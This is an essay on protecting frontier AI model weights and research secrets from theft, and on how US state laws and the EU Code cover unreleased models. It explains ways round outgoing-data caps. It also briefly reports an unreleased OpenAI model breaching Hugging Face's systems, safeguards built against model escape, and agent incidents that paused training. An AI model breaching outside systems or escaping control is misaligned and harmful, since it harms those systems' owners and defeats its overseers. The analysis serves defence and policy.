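| 10 megabytes a second | 12 | 108 | 241 |
| 1.3 megabytes a second | 89 | 31 | 164 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 116 | 4 | 137 |
| 0.45 megabytes a second | 257 | 0 | 0 |

A cap of 1 megabyte a second would make stealing a released model almost pointless, because the thief would finish just as an equally capable open-weight model appeared. Under the same cap, a thief who started on the first day of internal use would finish more than four months before that open-weight model appeared.

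A cap also gives the laboratory more time to notice a theft. Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025. Its systems look for unusual outgoing traffic and can block it, and the company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish before being detected, even with deep access to its network. If a laboratory had a 2 per cent chance each day of spotting the transfer, it would catch a 12-day theft about 22 per cent of the time and an 89-day theft about 83 per cent of the time. The daily chance would probably be lower for a slow transfer, though, because it is easier to hide in ordinary traffic.

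This method suits unreleased models much better than popular products. A token is about four bytes of text, so a cap of 1.3 megabytes a second still allows 28 billion tokens of output a day, far more than a laboratory's staff could read. A public service needs much more. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. If a tenth of those were answers to customers, it was sending out about 16 terabytes of text a day, more than the size of a 10-terabyte model.

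There are several ways round a cap:

- The thief can shrink the file. Storing each number with half the precision halves the copying time and usually costs little in quality.
- The thief can copy from several places at once. If ten data centres hold the model and each has its own cap of 1.3 megabytes a second, taking a tenth from each cuts 89 days to 9.
- The thief can carry the file out. A single large hard drive holds 10 terabytes, so a cap is only as good as the guards and locks around the machines.

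The number of sites that hold the weights is a concern for released models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Claude's weights go to many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, whose staff might be able to reach them. An Anthropic employee replied that they had the impression the company was highly protected even against partners' staff with physical access to the machines, but that they didn't know every detail of how it had vetted those partners. A laboratory can avoid much of this problem for an internal model by keeping it at one site.

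### Why a cap fails for secrets

No practical cap on outgoing traffic can delay the theft of a secret that is only a few kilobytes long. To make the single kilobyte in Dean's forecast take 90 days to leave, a laboratory would have to limit its outgoing traffic to about one letter every two hours.

Secrets also leak outside the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal research methods, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting a researcher to reveal them in conversation. The security experts they consulted worried most about people, especially employees who say too much at conferences or parties. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

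The main defence is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. This is much harder than guarding a file, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. But a secret method is only worth protecting until a better one replaces it or a rival finds it independently, which can take anything from weeks to years. A laboratory could therefore concentrate on protecting the few methods it expects to stay ahead for longest.

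### Where the laboratories stand

Outside estimates of the laboratories' security have risen by perhaps one level since 2024.

| Date | Source | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Most laboratories between SL2 and SL3 |
| December 2024 | Dean | OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2, Google perhaps at SL3 |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, a few perhaps with some SL4 measures, some much lower |
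| Mid-2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Roughly SL3 |

The first estimate comes from a talk by Ladish (2024), *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, and used to work on Anthropic's security team. The third comes from a talk by Thiergart (2025), *Security*. Thiergart is a leader of a task force of about 40 people who want American laboratories to be able to reach SL5. All four estimates are informed guesses rather than audits, and they don't always measure the same thing. Dean, for instance, asks whether a laboratory could stop a given attacker from taking the weights within two months, only about a quarter of the time Mythos Preview stayed ahead.

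SL3 may also provide less security than it used to. RAND defines its levels by the people and money an attack takes, and AI makes attackers more productive. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites figures showing the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed working attack fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A laboratory that left its defences unchanged would probably become less secure each year.

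The known breaches in 2026 gave outsiders access to a restricted model and to a product's source code, but not to a leading laboratory's weights. In March, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, a group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day the company opened the model to selected partners.

In October, the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. 金融界's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) relays the Washington Post's account of a draft report by Cathedral. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration and sales, and reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software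 without success, and that Cathedral never reached model weights or the code of its AI systems. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken its bug-bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

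If both accounts are accurate, Anthropic protected its weights much better than its conversations. That is somewhat reassuring about the risk of weight theft. But a rival seeking research methods would look in conversations about advanced models, and a start-up reached those in an afternoon and an evening. A hostile intruder would not have reported the intrusion, so Anthropic would have had to detect it with its own alarms.

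By May 2025 Anthropic had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at skilled attackers who don't work for a state. Two people have to approve any access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and the network limits outgoing data. Anthropic said at the time that the first version of its defences would almost certainly have faults. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts the approved-software rule as an SL4 measure, but it counts the data limits only as progress towards SL4, which requires them to be enforced in hardware rather than in the network. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them. In December both companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models, without explaining how.

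### Stricter protection for riskier models

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security," in which a laboratory would identify the internal models that are riskier than its best public model and protect them more strictly by default. Their security would have to stop at least OC4 attackers, one level above the essay's estimate of laboratories' current security.

The laboratory would first need a full list of its internal models, including modified copies of public ones. It would then assess what each model can do, which company systems it can reach, what a thief could do with it, and how it differs from the version it came from. That would keep the laboratory from overlooking a model just because nobody plans to release it.

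The exclusive period is a good reason to sort models this way. Rivals gain most from stealing a new research model because it has the longest time left before they can match it. A copy of a public model that lacks safeguards needs strict protection only until an open-weight model is equally capable, and most model organisms could have ordinary security from the start. As open models catch up, a laboratory could move older models to cheaper protection and keep the strictest controls for the newest.

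An internal model has no customers, so fewer people complain when strict security makes it inconvenient to use. The company can also learn how strict security works on a few models before extending it to others.

The proposal is hardest to apply to the models that most need protection. A model that speeds up research has to read the laboratory's code, start training runs and look at the results. If the model is inside a sealed area, most of the systems it uses, and the people who maintain them, have to be there too. The sealed area could grow to contain most of the company's research. A laboratory might keep the area smaller by letting staff send requests in and receive text back, but it would then have to check that traffic without slowing the work that makes the model valuable.

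SL4 seems a reasonable target for internal research models in late 2026. On moderate assumptions, stealing one would advance a rival with plenty of chips by one to four months, and even the most capable states run only a few OC5 operations. A state might not use one of those operations for a gain of that size, but it might use one to steal a model that can find weaknesses in widely used encryption, as unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have helped to do. If internal models start to make research several times faster, they will need SL5.

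### What the highest level would require

Thiergart thinks SL5 could involve air-gapping, or cutting a system off from all outside networks. It would also mean radically simplifying the systems that train and run models, since every extra component gives attackers another way in. Nobody is sure whether a laboratory could still serve a model to users at SL5 or would have to use it only internally. A model can itself be an insider risk, and Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some training in the summer because of incidents involving their AI agents.

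Protecting research methods to the same standard would affect people's lives as well as their computers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level of protection might involve, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level for research secrets | Computers | Staff | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No personal devices or removable storage for AI research | Background screening, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Clear desks, screens hidden from windows |
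| 4 | Networks for sensitive work cut off from outside, no wireless internet | Limits on foreign travel, duty to report relationships, remote work only from approved places | Soundproof and radio-shielded rooms, searches on leaving |
| 5 | No sharing outside approved areas | Security clearance or similar, no remote work, no one with access to two of the most secret projects | Isolated, hardened sites, possibly with living quarters |

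The experts agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the top ones. Most people from intelligence agencies considered shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money. Few disputed that the strictest measures would be costly, but the experts disagreed about whether a company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

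SL5 would also take a long time to reach. Dean estimated that going from SL3 to SL5 for weights would take about a year if the government treated it as a top priority. In 2025, Thiergart's task force aimed to make SL5 possible within three years, though Thiergart thought it was needed in one or two. Ladish cites a RAND estimate that some of the research could take as long as five years. Even Dean's estimate of a year is longer than the 253 days that Mythos Preview stayed ahead. A laboratory therefore has to start building this protection well before it has a model that needs it, beginning with what takes longest, such as secure buildings and staff vetting.

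### The cost in research time

The main burden of security may be slower work rather than money, as Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can help improve the model. If researchers can't discuss each other's work, fewer people spot mistakes. Staff already complain about company phones and two-step logins, and would complain more if they had to leave their electronics at home. A laboratory would soon drop rules that halved its pace or drove its researchers to a competitor.

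Recruitment is a particular problem because many of the best researchers in American laboratories are not American citizens, and ordinary government clearances would exclude many of them. Thiergart adds that the clearance process is too slow for the industry, and she doubts that leading engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. If strict rules drove such people to a foreign rival, they would take their knowledge with them, causing the kind of leak the rules were meant to prevent.

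A rough calculation shows how much slowing down a laboratory should accept if it cares only about its lead. Suppose security reduces the chance of theft by p and slows the laboratory's research by a fraction c. Over an exclusive period E, the laboratory loses c × v₁ × E research-months, where v₁ is the speed of research with its internal model. It denies the rival p × (v₁ − v₀) × E on average, where v₀ is the rival's speed without that model. The two are equal when

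c = p × (1 − v₀ ÷ v₁)

The length of the exclusive period cancels out of the calculation. If security cuts the chance of theft from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the reduction, p, is 0.4. With the speeds used earlier for late 2026 (1.7 and 1.2), c is about 12 per cent. If internal models made research five times as fast, c would be 30 per cent. Both values of c roughly halve for a rival with a fifth of the laboratory's chips, because each of its research-months is worth about half as much.

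The calculation leaves out misuse, which would justify a larger sacrifice. It also treats all American laboratories as one, although a laboratory that slows down to improve its security loses ground to the others. A 12 per cent slowdown would set it back about six weeks over a year, which is half of a three-month lead over its nearest competitor. Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 might take a third of a company's budget, and expected at least some companies to refuse to spend that much.

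Sharing the cost would help. Governments could fund research into better security tools, as they do for nuclear safety, or require the same standard of everyone. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance among possible projects, and a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage first. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells security assessments to laboratories, but the argument for sharing costs doesn't depend on those authors.

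### Can anyone stop a state?

Brundage accepts that laboratories will probably fail to protect most of their research secrets, since an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence. But he thinks they can protect the weights of their best models, because the weights are an enormous file and almost nobody needs direct access to it. Customers and researchers can send a model questions, and even retrain it, through an interface without ever receiving the file.

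In his sketch of a secure data centre, weights can leave only with approval from several people. Equipment at both ends of each cable allows only certain kinds of requests and replies, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual prompts a review. Guards watch everyone who goes near the chips, and well-funded teams repeatedly try to break in to test the defences. The aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than building one.

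Brundage's best precedent is the secret keys that secure websites rely on. Some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet companies use them constantly and rarely lose them. The comparison is limited because a key fits inside one tamper-proof device, whereas a large model has to run across many chips. He therefore wants investment in confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. He wrote in 2025 that the available versions could not yet handle full-size models. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked this technology fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

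The plan would do less against a rival laboratory with plenty of chips, because it might gain more from stolen methods than from stolen weights. Brundage replies that methods are valuable only because they lead to better weights or better use of them, and only to someone with enough computing power. This answers the objection only if the rival is very short of chips.

Pessimists doubt that even the weights are safe. Ladish, who considers the problem solvable, gives examples of what they fear. China stole plans for the F-35 fighter by starting with less secure contractors. It also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including private details useful for blackmail. Brundage himself mentions the sabotage of Iran's heavily guarded uranium plant at Natanz. In each case, a government had strong reasons to protect the target but failed to do so.

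One participant in an online discussion wanted security that would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of holding against a top-priority Chinese effort for two years. A critic with experience in formal security work replied that nobody could protect a file in constant use that well, and that no laboratory would adopt the necessary measures anyway. In his experience, organisations told they need a strict measure refuse it, then adopt a weaker one and treat it as equivalent.

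The critic may well be right about two years, but a single model usually needs protection for less time than that. If a laboratory's defences have a 50 per cent chance of holding for two years, and the risk is the same every day, they have about a 79 per cent chance of holding for 253 days. The laboratory still has an even chance of losing at least one model within the two years, because it keeps making new ones. But if it notices the theft and shuts the thief out, it loses only one model, which will be out of date within months. If it doesn't notice, the thief can take the next one too. Imperfect security can therefore be worth having, provided the laboratory is good at detecting thefts. It would be much less reassuring for a model so powerful that stealing it once and using it for a few months could decide the race.

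## Do laws and company policies cover models before release?

A model is worth stealing before the public can use it, but many AI safety checks happen just before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that this approach suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. A powerful model can do harm while still inside the company, because someone may steal it, staff may misuse it, or it may act against its developer's wishes.

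Theft is the hardest of these risks to undo. A company can withdraw a model to stop customers from misusing it, and end internal use to stop staff from doing so, but thieves can still take the weights of a model nobody is using. METR therefore wants laboratories to test models before wide internal use, and to secure their weights before developing more powerful ones. Researchers who work with dangerous pathogens already have to take precautions long before anyone uses the results.

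A security duty that began at public release would have missed the first 105 of the 253 days that Claude Mythos Preview stayed ahead. At the rate assumed earlier, half a research-month per month, a rival could have gained about 1.7 research-months in those 105 days. A rule can also end too early if it lapses when open models catch up in general ability but not in the skill a thief wants.

### California's SB 53

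California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. It must also cover risks from internal use, and how the company reviews those risks before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

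These duties begin early, because a company counts as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a model that it intends to take past the computing limit. They also continue when open models catch up. The Act excludes the risk from information only if people can already get it in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A laboratory therefore can't dismiss the risk from its model's advice on weapons just because an open-weight model gives the same advice.

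The Act doesn't define "unreleased". The word could cover all weights that a company hasn't published, including those of its commercial products. Or it could cover only models that the public can't yet use, in which case this part of the duty would end when sales begin. For Mythos Preview, it would have ended up to 148 days before the weights stopped being worth stealing.

The computing limit could be a bigger gap, since most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less computing power than the limit. The Act counts later reinforcement learning as well as the first training run, but a model could still fall below the limit while being ahead of every public rival. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend whether to change the definition.

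The Act would also let some thefts go unreported. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or leads to a type of catastrophe the Act lists. If a foreign state copied a model and quietly used it for research, the laboratory would apparently not have to report the theft under this law.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security either, and mostly holds companies to their own promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and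 the median was 18 per cent. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and penalties for broken promises give companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments bring the act into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

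The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same computing limit and wording about unreleased weights and extensive internal use. It also repeats California's narrow definition of a reportable theft.

New York is stricter than California about procedure. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and they have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Both states require summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company can choose another reasonable schedule in California by informing the state, but New York has to agree to the change. New York's financial regulator can write further rules, so the state could fill some of these gaps without a new law.

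### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the duties for these models from August 2, 2025, and enforcement from August 2, 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. General-purpose models have separate rules, so the postponement doesn't seem to affect their security.

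The Code's security commitment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the "entire model lifecycle", including development before a model goes on sale. Companies may add protections in stages as a model becomes more capable, and must keep those protections until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The commitment fits the theft risk better than either state law because it clearly covers a closed model's weights after release.

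But a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. A model that stays closed can therefore lose protection as soon as a better open-weight model appears. This clause of the Code doesn't specify which capabilities count or how to compare them. Those choices could move the date protection ends by months, as they did for Epoch AI's estimate of the public lag.

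A company that signs the Code chooses its own security goal, which must name the attackers it wants to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others it expects. The Code doesn't explicitly list states, but a company with a leading model would find it hard to claim that it doesn't expect attacks from them.

The Code is stronger than the state laws on reporting theft. It lists the exfiltration of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies must report within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody has been hurt.

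The EU rules are weakest for models that are never put on the market. A company must send the EU's AI Office a full report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop other models, but by then that internal use may have lasted for months. If the company never puts the model on the market, it may never have to send a report. The security commitment may not apply either, since the Act's duties fall mainly on companies that put models on the European market.

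### What companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Eleven promise to protect model weights, and eight set conditions for halting development. Six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) also treat AI research or self-improvement as a dangerous ability. This matters for the head-start reason for protecting models, because the state laws don't list faster AI research as a catastrophic risk.

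OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two main thresholds. A model with "High" ability in a tracked field needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model with "Critical" ability also needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The policy has no computing threshold, so it could cover an internal model that the state laws miss. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI hadn't yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

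In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation for all work with the model and constant monitoring whenever it used tools. The monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest intended products for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical.

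OpenAI designed many of these measures to keep a model from escaping. Another of its unreleased models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Tighter networks and fewer standing privileges also make models harder to steal.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety policy, most of which dates to 2023. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

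OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53 and the European Code, is narrower. Its risk assessments cover released models and, only "in some cases", internal models that might evade oversight. The security section is broader, and in it OpenAI promises encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs for unreleased weights. OpenAI might therefore protect the weights of a research model that seems unlikely to evade oversight, but not assess what a thief could do with it.

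### When a rival does less

Some policies let a company do less if its competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

The security argument is that guarding a model achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable one from a careless competitor. This resembles the European exemption, except that only people who can break in can get a badly guarded model.

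Suppose two companies have equal models, and a state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing each. The chance that it gets neither is 25 per cent. If one company cuts its own risk to 10 per cent, that chance rises to 45 per cent. If the other then does the same, it rises to 81 per cent. Each company's effort helps more when the other also makes one, but the first to act still makes it less likely that the state gets a model. A clause that excuses a company when rivals do less therefore gives up this benefit, and two companies with such clauses could each wait for the other.

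### A research model under each rule

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations purely to speed up its own AI research. No public model is as good at that work, and the laboratory doesn't plan to sell its model. The table assumes that both state laws are in force and that the European Code applies.

| What happens | SB 53 | RAISE Act | European Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins | The company's framework must describe how it secures the weights | The same, in detail | Security must suit the model's abilities |
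| Staff start to use the model widely | The company reviews the risks as its framework describes | The same | The company decides whether the risks are acceptable |
| Internal use continues | Regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk | The same, on a schedule the state accepts | No report on a model that is never sold |
| A rival copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No duty to report | No duty to report | Report within five days of learning of it |
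| An open model overtakes it in general ability | Duties continue | Duties continue | Security duty ends |

If the laboratory had used 8 × 10^25 operations instead, the model would fall outside both state laws. The European rules would probably still apply, because they presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. That limit may soon be too low. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the limit within a few years.

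Even a model above 10^26 operations might get only light protection in the United States. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one where a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons, committing crimes without supervision or escaping control. This definition doesn't cover giving a rival two extra months of AI research, so a laboratory could honestly conclude that its research model poses little catastrophic risk and describe modest security for it.

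OpenAI's policy fits this case better because a research model could reach the High level in self-improvement even if it were useless for weapons, and would then need security controls during development. But OpenAI can rewrite that policy and is now doing so.

### Should protection end when open models catch up?

The exemption in the European Code follows from one reason for security, preventing misuse, but a comparison of general ability may be too crude even for that purpose. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro has passed Claude Fable 5 on a general index, but its hacking skills are deliberately weakened. Judged by the index alone, Fable 5 would be exempt, though it might still be the better tool for an attacker. Companies are supposed to interpret every commitment in the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risks, so a regulator could reasonably require a comparison of each dangerous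 skill.

If the reason for protecting a model is to preserve the laboratory's head start, comparing it with open models on general ability can be badly misleading. Suppose an open-weight model overtakes the laboratory's research model on a general index, but a rival would do research at 1.7 times its unaided pace with the research model and only 1.3 times with the open one. While that difference lasts, stealing the lower-scoring model would give the rival an extra 0.4 months of unaided research every month, or 2.4 months in half a year.

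Regulators could add AI research to the skills they compare, but skill at research is hard to measure. TasteVal's estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was so uncertain that such a test could miss a large difference in research value between two models. General benchmarks are much cheaper, and a company needs to know when it may stop paying for security.

European law arguably has no reason to protect an American company's lead over China. The Code addresses systemic risk, so a rival's head start seems to matter under it only if it makes a disaster more likely, for example by leaving less time for safety work. A government worried about its country's lead would therefore need another rule. The exemption permits weaker security but does not require it, and a laboratory would probably keep guarding a model that still gave it an advantage over its competitors.

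### Telling the government about hidden models

A government can't help protect a model it doesn't know exists. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney want the American government to learn more about internal models through expanded evaluations, and to share intelligence that would help laboratories defend themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine companies' products, internal use of AI and information security. The auditors would see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on.

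The main objection to disclosure is that it creates another target for spies. METR, which favours more openness, accepts that openness can come at the expense of security and that hiding a model's existence provides some protection. A spy who obtained summaries from every leading laboratory would know which one to attack first. New York's law lets officials pass the summaries on to other government bodies, while California's doesn't list them among the reports officials may share. If a laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of leaking a fact, sharing it with two agencies that each have an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking it raises the overall chance to about 19 per cent.

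The contents of the reports matter more than how many people hold them. The European Code calls for a high-level description of the techniques a company will use to develop its model over the next six months. It also calls for information that shows how the risks are changing, such as a summary of any new architecture that makes computing much more efficient. A few such pages might be more useful to a rival laboratory than the weights. A report on what a model can do and how well the company protects it would help officials judge the danger without showing anyone how to build the model.

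Officials or auditors could also read the most sensitive material at the laboratory, without keeping copies elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They describe four levels of audit, the highest of which could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so for now a government would have to partly trust a laboratory's claim that it has disclosed all its models.
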